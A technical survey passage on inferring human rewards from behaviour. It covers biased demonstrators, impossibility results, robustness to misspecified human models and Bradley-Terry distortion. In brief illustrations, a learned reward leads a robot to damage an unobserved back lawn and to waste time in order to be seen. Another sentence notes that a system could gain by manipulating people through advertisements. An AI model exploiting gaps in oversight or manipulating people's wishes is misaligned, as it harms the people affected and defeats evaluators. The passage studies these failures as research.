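A short-sighted person's behaviour can reveal more about their reward than a perfect planner's. In one example, a person walks across a small grid of ice and holes to one of two rewards, slipping sideways one time in five. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner detours round a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases, so the robot can't learn what the smaller one is worth. A short-sighted person who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is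 worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a robot that knows about the short-sightedness can infer its value.

Random errors can help for the same reason. The courier owner's rate of mistakes shows how much better path B is. Chan and colleagues prove noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect planning, but the proof assumes the robot has the exact choice probabilities. At β = 1, a person errs about once in 8,100 choices if one action is better by 9 units and about once in 22,000 if it is better by 10, so in practice the robot would need tens of thousands of observations to distinguish the two cases.

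Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible weights on speed. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, its behaviour was much the same for all four weights and gave the robot almost no information. When it planned only 3 steps ahead, the robot gained about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the weight. The 3-step driver with the highest weight on speed went off the road to overtake, which was a bad demonstration of driving but identified the driver's preference.

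All of these benefits depend on the robot having the correct model of the person. When it instead assumed a noisy-rational person with β = 10, the posterior was often worse than the prior, so the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In a version of the ice grid, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger, more distant one. The robot takes the walk as evidence that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much. Using the wrong model affected the inference more than switching between correctly modelled biases did.

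Part of that drop in performance comes from the choice of β and of score. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, and at β = 10 a robot draws confident conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimists. A rough model of the bias may also be enough to improve inference. In many of the simulations, the robot did much better than under the noisy-rational assumption when it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better even when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other, confusing a low discount factor with a short horizon.

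### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, a designer can't avoid choosing a bias model by considering every possible one and inferring the right one from behaviour. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

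Even in the easiest case, where the designer already knows what the person would do in every situation, behaviour puts no restriction on the reward. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. This differs from the ambiguity that remains when the human model is correct, which demonstrations in varied environments can reduce.

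Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Suppose the courier's owner always takes path B.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot that maximises this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: take path B whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the owner does, 0 for anything else | Copy the owner, mistakes included |
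| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the owner does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the owner does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct pair also produces a pair that fits the behaviour. If the owner is a fairly good planner who dislikes damage to lawns, the same behaviour fits a planner who likes damage to lawns but is equally good at getting the opposite of what they want. A robot that accepted this explanation would seek out lawns.

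Their poker example involves no such perverse planner. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob, who could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice would call under either one because her beliefs about who will win also differ.

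### Half of the worst possible loss

If any reward is possible, perhaps the robot can at least choose a policy that is never very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about rewards that a machine observes only in corrupted form. For every policy the robot might choose, there is some reward function for which

regret of that policy ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward

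The bound follows from considering a reward R together with its opposite, −R. Whatever the robot does, its regret under R is the best achievable total minus its own total, and its regret under −R is its own total minus the worst achievable total, with all totals measured under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is at least half that difference. Choosing the R with the largest difference gives the bound.

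In the courier example, if path B is better by 10 under one reward and worse by 10 under its opposite, a robot that tosses a coin does 5 worse on average than the better path under either reward. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. This limit applies to the worst case among all conceivable rewards. It matters little to a designer who has good reason to rule out the opposite reward, so its relevance depends on where that reason comes from.

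### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. The same preference might seem to exclude the degenerate pairs, because they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has a formal part and an informal part.

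The formal half shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to that simplest pair gives a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, this instruction is "give 1 if the action matches the policy, and otherwise 0". Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant. Reversing the signs of the correct planner and reward also takes only a few symbols.

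In the informal half, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how large each human bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under them the person either never errs or always errs maximally. People also disagree about what counts as an error, both across cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

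The argument that the correct pair of goals and planning is more complex than the degenerate pairs has a gap. It requires the correct pair's description to be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. If human behaviour comes from something like goals and imperfect planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might have to contain both, which would make the correct pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. The failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating goals from errors is weak evidence against this.

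Closing the gap would not rule out the opposite reward. The correct pair and its opposite differ in length by only a few symbols, and the programming language determines which is shorter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit. If maximising is a basic command and minimising takes 10 extra bits, the prior would favour the correct pair by about 1,000 to 1. In a language where minimising is basic, it could favour the opposite pair instead.

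Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the language, and that the correct pair could have the shortest code in a sufficiently strange one. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the simple operations above are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. When scientists compare theories that make different predictions, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. Compatible pairs make identical predictions about the person, so no amount of data about the person's behaviour can outweigh that choice here.

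One might object that the argument proves too much, because the history of the universe can also be split into laws and starting conditions in degenerate ways, such as an empty start and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists seem to manage. But physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run, and a designer who knows a person's whole policy can already predict what the person will do. The designer needs to split the policy into preferences and a way of acting on them to decide what a robot should do on the person's behalf, and no further observation of the person's choices would help make that split.

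Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length makes the indifferent pair no more complex than before. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but other pairs could meet this requirement by dividing the complexity equally.

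### What counts as a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. They compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

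The definition covers more than moral principles. The noisy-rational model is such an assumption, because it equates doing something more often with wanting it more. The list of types of people that Evans and colleagues considered is another, since it includes people who give in to temptation but nobody who aims to fail.

Asking people what they want helps only if the designer assumes that they mostly try to tell the truth about such things. Speaking is also behaviour, and some planner would produce the same words whatever the speaker wanted. If the courier's owner says "I thought path B took two minutes", the designer needs this assumption to correct the estimate of g. The assumption is mild, and most people would accept it.

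Examining the person's brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two possible programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her program would know what she wanted, provided that a variable named something like "chance of winning" stood for that. A brain has no labelled variables, so an observer would have to decide what its parts represent.

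The choice of assumption matters in practice when a machine can influence people. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. The purchase is consistent both with a rational person who wanted the product and with a person whose judgement the advertisement overrode. A system that assumes the first explanation has an incentive to show more such advertisements, and could even gain by steering people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

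### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would let them learn a person's planner from data. They first assume that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily in each new task, but not the opposite reward, since a person who consistently minimises −R acts just like one who maximises R. So they also assume either that the designer knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

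Each version leads to an algorithm that represents the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates planning with the Bellman equation. The first algorithm is given the rewards for some tasks. It trains the network to predict behaviour from those rewards, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks. The second algorithm, which is given no rewards, starts with a network trained to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

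The 2019 tests used 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated this. Each also had a version with noisy-rational errors. The first algorithm learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

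| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to assume noisy-rational behaviour | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner in place of the network, assuming near-optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

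Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The second algorithm scored only 3 per cent when it did not start from an optimal planner. This fits the impossibility result, because nothing then favoured the correct pair over its opposite.

Shah and colleagues judge that the benefit of learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the first algorithm 87. Their judgement holds for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners, and it scored lower overall across the twelve demonstrators.

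The test is also weaker evidence about bias than it seems. When demonstrators had no noise, a network that assumed optimal behaviour scored about as well for most of the biased demonstrators as for the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot can do well in these grids by finding the best square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators still ended up on it. Much of the advantage of learning the planner therefore came from adapting to the amount of noise. A task in which the bias changed where the demonstrator ended up, as it did for Alice, would be a harder test.

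*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples from many tasks with known rewards. The paper proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the posterior mean of the reward. For every type of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the algorithm with known rewards. This suggests that the earlier losses came more from the difficulty of learning and inverting a planner than from the problem itself.

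The method can also use behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one simulated experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations made no progress.

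This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and the true reward of 10,000 states. In a related test, where the demonstrator circled a wrong position, the score on the pick-and-place task fell from 78 to 2 per cent with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. On the simpler task of reaching a point, it fell from 93 to 50 per cent. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the robot sometimes learned a reward that it could exploit without doing the task.

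Neither approach contradicts the impossibility result, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone can't. The experimenter sets those rewards for simulated demonstrators, but for people somebody has to assign them, as Ghosal and colleagues did, or judge what the person wanted, which reintroduces the normative assumption as a label. Shah and colleagues add that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned on tasks with known rewards may not apply to other tasks.

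Schwarzer and colleagues' method also requires people to behave the same way when the network is used as they did in the training data. Suppose all the owners in the training data believed that path B takes 2 minutes. The network would learn, correctly for them, that an owner who takes path B 73 per cent of the time has g = 1. If the next owner has timed the path and takes it equally often, the true value of g is 3, but the network will still output 1.

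## What happens when the human model is wrong

Nobody has an exact model of human behaviour, and a model learned from one group of people may not fit someone else. Theorists have proved that a slightly wrong model can lead to a badly wrong reward in some cases and only a slightly wrong one in others. The results differ mainly because the theorists make different assumptions about which rewards are possible.

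### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a human model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Let M be the designer's model, H the way the person really behaves, and R* the true reward. With unlimited data, the designer knows the policy H(R*) and looks for a reward R̂ that explains it:

M(R̂) = H(R*)

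M is robust to H if every such R̂ is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R̂ to have the same optimal policies as R*, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. M must also be able to produce every policy that H produces, because otherwise no reward would fit some of H's policies and the outcome would depend on the algorithm.

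A model in which the person never errs is not robust to any misspecification. It assumes that the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones. If they are not optimal under R*, the inferred reward will still make them optimal, so its optimal policies will differ from those of R*. Even when the model is correct, the stricter standard cannot be met, because optimal behaviour does not reveal how the person would rank worse policies.

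The noisy-rational model is more robust. It recovers the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of errors. Suppose the courier's owner has g = 3 and picks the worse path 10 per cent of the time, however much worse it is. A designer who assumes noisy-rational choice with β = 1 will estimate g = 4.2, which is too high but still sends the robot round the lawn. The guarantee does not cover the owner who wrongly believed that path B takes 2 minutes, because that owner chose the worse path most often.

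Under the stricter standard, the noisy-rational model tolerates only errors in β. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, by redistribution among an action's possible outcomes, or by a positive scale factor. Shaping and redistribution do not change noisy-rational behaviour. Only the scale factor can therefore make the person's behaviour differ from the model's prediction, and rescaling the reward is the same as changing β. The causal version of the maximum-entropy model likewise tolerates only errors in its noise parameter.

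This tolerance requires β to be the same in every state. Suppose the owner can cross or go round a lawn, and then cross or go round a flower bed. Going round is better by 1 unit at the lawn and by 2 units at the flower bed. The owner has β = 4 at the lawn and β = 1 at the flower bed, so the log odds of going round are 4 and 2. A designer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer advantages of 4 and 2. The robot will still go round both if it can. But if its battery allows only one detour, it will go round the lawn and cross the flower bed, which loses 2 units. Crossing the lawn instead would have lost only 1.

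The candidate rewards must also include the rescaled ones. Fixing the weight on minutes at −1 excluded them, so a wrong β could distort g.

### How far a small error can move the reward

The 2023 analysis counts two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between them. To compute it, Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, rescale that to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other can lose only a small share of the difference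 in return between the best and worst policies.

They find that if the discount factor or transition probabilities assumed for the designer are wrong by any amount, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. By their formula, though, two perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

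Their construction for the discount factor needs only three states. For example, a courier robot can drive straight from the depot to the customer or stop at a kiosk on the way. The owner multiplies the value of each later step by 0.90, but the designer assumes 0.91. Any reward that fits the owner's behaviour under the designer's assumption can be changed by adding 910 to the leg from the depot to the kiosk and subtracting 1,000 from the leg from the kiosk to the customer. The new reward fits equally well under that assumption because the changes cancel (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0). With the owner's factor of 0.90, they add 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 to the value of the kiosk route, which may be enough to make it look better when it is not. Larger changes would have the same effect if the two discount factors were closer together.

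The harm from a wrong human model depends on how the robot uses the inferred reward. Under the noisy-rational model, if the robot plans in the same environment and with the same wrong discount factor it used to infer the reward, it will take the actions the owner takes most often, because the errors in learning and planning cancel. The errors can cause harm once someone corrects the discount factor or moves the robot to a different environment.

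The construction for transition probabilities works like the earlier example of marks on lawns, where a one-percentage-point error in the chance of a mark was enough to make an extreme reward harmful.

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in the observed policy. They prove that under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking. In the courier example with β = 1, an owner for whom path B is better by 0.01 minutes chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and an owner for whom it is worse by 0.01 minutes chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the ranking. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof concerns only rewards very close to zero. Setting a minimum size for the reward would not help, because shaping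 can account for almost all of that size without affecting the ranking. But the owner loses only 0.01 minutes per trip if the robot gets the ranking wrong. That error is the largest possible under the distance, which ignores the reward's scale.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of troublesome rewards can rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might exclude such pairs. The courier example supports this. Suppose the owner discounts each minute by 0.90, the designer assumes 0.91, the lawn crossing falls in the first minute, and only g is unknown. The error in the discount factor then moves the estimate of g by just 0.04 minutes. However, restricting the candidates works only if the true reward is among those that remain.

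### A bound under stronger assumptions

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a designer who estimates reward parameters by maximum likelihood. They measure error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

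A small error in the human model can lead the designer to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state but who causes this failure. This person's probabilities differ from the model's only around the exact actions in the data. A steering angle of 37.2 degrees is one of infinitely many, so a narrow spike or dip in probability there hardly changes the overall distribution. But the designer's data consist entirely of such angles, so the inference relies on the model's probabilities exactly where they are wrong.

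Hong and colleagues claim that the squared error in this construction exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. This cannot be true in general. With one parameter and the designer's estimate in the middle of its range, no candidate is further from the estimate than half the range, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the largest squared distance. An error of that size would still be serious, but the construction requires someone to tailor the person's behaviour to the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

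Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the states the person visits, with the reward set to its true value. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2 in the parameter's own units. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the human model is sure to tighten the guarantee.

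The bound is more useful when c is larger. In the courier example at β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the values of g the designer considers, where p is the probability of taking path B. If g lies between 1 and 3, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of 0.10. If g may be as high as 10, c falls to about 0.0003, and the same divergence allows a squared error of about 60. The bound is then useless, because an owner with g = 9 and one with g = 10 behave almost identically.

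Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause. For a short-sighted person, the bound is proportional to the difference between the true and assumed discount factors. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, the designer would have to know the discount factor to within about 0.00002. The actual divergence may be far smaller than the bound, so experiments are a better guide to how much these biases matter.

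### Tests on grids and a moon landing

The first tests used three small grids with a goal, lava that traps the agent, and a nearer waypoint worth 1 unit. The designer had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error. As each bias grew, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

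The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others were still learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues pooled their games and trained a policy to imitate the players. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The designer's model started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers mixed in the imitation policy with increasing probability. The reward error fell as the model came closer to the human policy, and no small error in the model led to a very wrong reward.

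This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Each task had a single unknown number, which leaves few ways for a reward to go wrong. Mixing in the human policy guarantees that the model moves towards the truth, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model might move it in the wrong direction. The data also came from a policy that imitated ten people's pooled games, so the test did not show how well the method infers a reward from any one person's games.

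### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best under the correct human model. Skalse and Abate allow any reward over states, actions and next states, so many rewards fit equally well. For example, if the parameters include an amount of shaping, changing that amount leaves the person's behaviour the same, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Then c = 0, and the bound in Hong and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. The additions of 910 and −1,000 in the kiosk example are changes of this kind.

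The two analyses also measure error differently. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical as parameters but give opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters because they do not know where the robot will use the reward, and they acknowledge that in some environments a small difference would cause a large loss. Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is hard to interpret and that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails.

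The theorems are therefore compatible, since they hold under different conditions. A designer with a few well-chosen features and varied demonstrations is closer to the conditions for the linear bound, while a neural network that can assign any reward to any step is closer to the conditions for the negative results. However, the network's training may favour simpler rewards than those used to prove the negative results.

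### Wrong options, missing features and hidden events

A designer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan as showing that a misspecified choice set can be catastrophic in some cases. In the earlier example of the locked gate, ten forced trips along path B would raise the designer's probability of g = 3 from 0.5 to 0.99995 at β = 1.

Overlooking an available option does less harm. If the designer overlooks a path and discards all trips along it, Luce's axiom implies that the remaining trips still give the correct odds between the other paths, so the designer loses some data but does not form a false belief.

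The designer's features may also be unable to express the true reward in any combination. Suppose g = 1, but the owner would also give up 2 minutes to avoid a dog that lives along path A. Path A is worth −5 and path B −4, so at β = 1 the owner takes path B 73 per cent of the time. A designer whose only features are minutes and lawns will estimate g = 3. In another town with the same two paths and no dog, the robot will go round a lawn that the owner would cross. Observing more trips in the first town would make the wrong estimate more precise, much as in Mindermann and colleagues' simulations.

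People who compare recordings may see only part of what happened. Suppose g = 3 and a camera covers the front lawn but not the back one. The robot has three ways to reach the customer.

| Route | True reward | Reward as it appears on camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, across the front lawn | −5 | −5 |
| 4 minutes, round both lawns | −4 | −4 |
| 3 minutes, across the back lawn | −6 | −3 |

An evaluator who trusts the recording will usually prefer the route across the back lawn, which is the worst of the three. If the reward model can distinguish the two lawns, it will learn that crossing the back one carries no penalty, and the robot will cross it and cause damage that nobody sees.

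A suspicious evaluator causes a different error. Suppose the 4-minute route is out of sight, and the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the robot crossed a lawn. The route seems to the evaluator to be worth −4 − 1.5 = −5.5. A 5-minute route in full view that crosses no lawn is worth −5, so the evaluator will tend to prefer it, and the robot will learn to waste a minute to be seen. A designer who knows what the evaluator saw and suspected can include both in the human model. This prevents the false conclusion but does not supply the missing information about the back lawn.

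### Truthful labels with the wrong likelihood

Even when an evaluator sees everything and answers truthfully, the designer may misinterpret the answers. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that predicts the probability of each outcome of a robot's action. In simulation, a robot arm pushed a small cube towards a goal past an object it should not touch. There were 12 possible outcomes, 9 of them hazardous. The researchers ran 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for every situation, so they knew the true probabilities.

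The 1.5-billion-parameter model was accurate to begin with. On new layouts, its estimates of the total probability of a hazard were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Shi and colleagues then trained it further on comparisons, in which a program with access to the actual outcome chose whichever of two outcome descriptions was closer to it. The training loss used the Bradley-Terry model with each outcome's predicted probability as its strength, so the chance that outcome i beats outcome j was pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

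But an outcome can win these comparisons without ever occurring. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Whenever it stops on the right, the middle is closer than the left to where it actually stopped, so the middle wins half its comparisons with the left. By symmetry, it also wins half its comparisons with the right. Left and right split their comparisons evenly too. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results perfectly by giving each of the three positions a probability of one third.

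After training with 64 comparisons per situation, the model's probability for outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced rose from 0.8 per cent to 39 per cent in one run and 43 per cent in another. More comparisons did not help, because the model was approaching the best fit under the loss. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that this best fit would put 37.9 per cent on such outcomes. When they trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's actual rule, the probability of these outcomes stayed below 1 per cent. In the left-and-right example, the middle would beat the left under that likelihood only when the cube has stopped on the right.

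The loss from worse decisions to accept or reject a push depended on which outcomes gained probability. With a safety threshold set before the comparisons, the retrained model wrongly rejected about 13 per cent of pushes, compared with 1.7 per cent before retraining. Resetting the threshold removed most of the loss, but doing so required knowing the true probabilities. Four of the outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that falls off the table and ends up on it. When Shi and colleagues excluded these and retrained the model, nearly 30 per cent of the probability still went to outcomes that did not occur, but the average loss was below 1 percentage point.

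These percentages come from one model, one simulated task and a judge with a known rule. They do not apply to ordinary reward models, whose scores nobody reads as frequencies. The ranking result is more relevant to ordinary reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda count when all pairs are equally likely to appear. Shi and colleagues drew most of their candidate outcomes from the model's own predictions, and the ranking differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations. How a designer selects pairs can therefore change which option ranks first.

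### What a learner can detect from its own data

A learner can detect a wrong assumption only if the data are improbable under every candidate reward. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness concerns the opposite case, in which some reward explains the behaviour exactly under the wrong model. If the reward is unrestricted, the noisy-rational model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A learner using this model with an unrestricted reward will therefore never detect a bad fit in a single environment, however wrong the model is.

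Restricting the reward makes errors easier to detect. In the first two towns, the courier's designer estimated β ≈ 0.69 and g = 3 from two observed ratios. Two unknowns can almost always fit two ratios, so the good fit was no evidence for the model. A third town, where going round takes 3 extra minutes, can test the model, which predicts that the owner will cross the lawn on 50 of 100 trips, give or take 5. If the owner crosses on 80, some assumption is wrong, though the designer can't tell which one from this result alone.

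| Wrong assumption | Sign in the learner's own data | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| β, with all weights free | None, but the ranking of policies is unaffected | Calibrate on an assigned reward |
| Discount factor | Poor fit across tasks with different delays, if the reward is restricted | Offer choices between earlier and later rewards |
| Transition probabilities | Actions lead to outcomes at unexpected rates | Test the actions directly |
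| Available options | The person never takes a path that they often take in similar places | Find out whether the path was open |
| Features | Choices that are improbable under every candidate reward | Ask for the reason |
| What the evaluator saw | Usually none | Show the full recording and ask again |
| Meaning of a comparison | Sometimes log odds that do not sum to zero around a loop | Compare predictions with recorded outcomes |

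In the cube example, the loop test would miss the error because the wrong likelihood fits those comparisons perfectly. A record of where the cube stopped would expose the error at once, since the model predicts that it would stop in the middle a third of the time.

A missing feature is sometimes easy to notice. Suppose the owner repeatedly steers the robot along a 5-minute path instead of path A, which takes 2 minutes. Both paths cross one lawn, so no value of g can explain the choice. At β = 1, each such choice has a probability of 0.047, and three in a row have a probability of about 1 in 9,400. If the robot re-estimates β from these choices, the estimate will fall to zero or below. With β held at zero, the robot will learn nothing about lawns from the owner's steering. This is safer than forcing the choices to fit minutes and lawns, but the robot will treat the steering as random even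 if the owner has a good reason for the detour.
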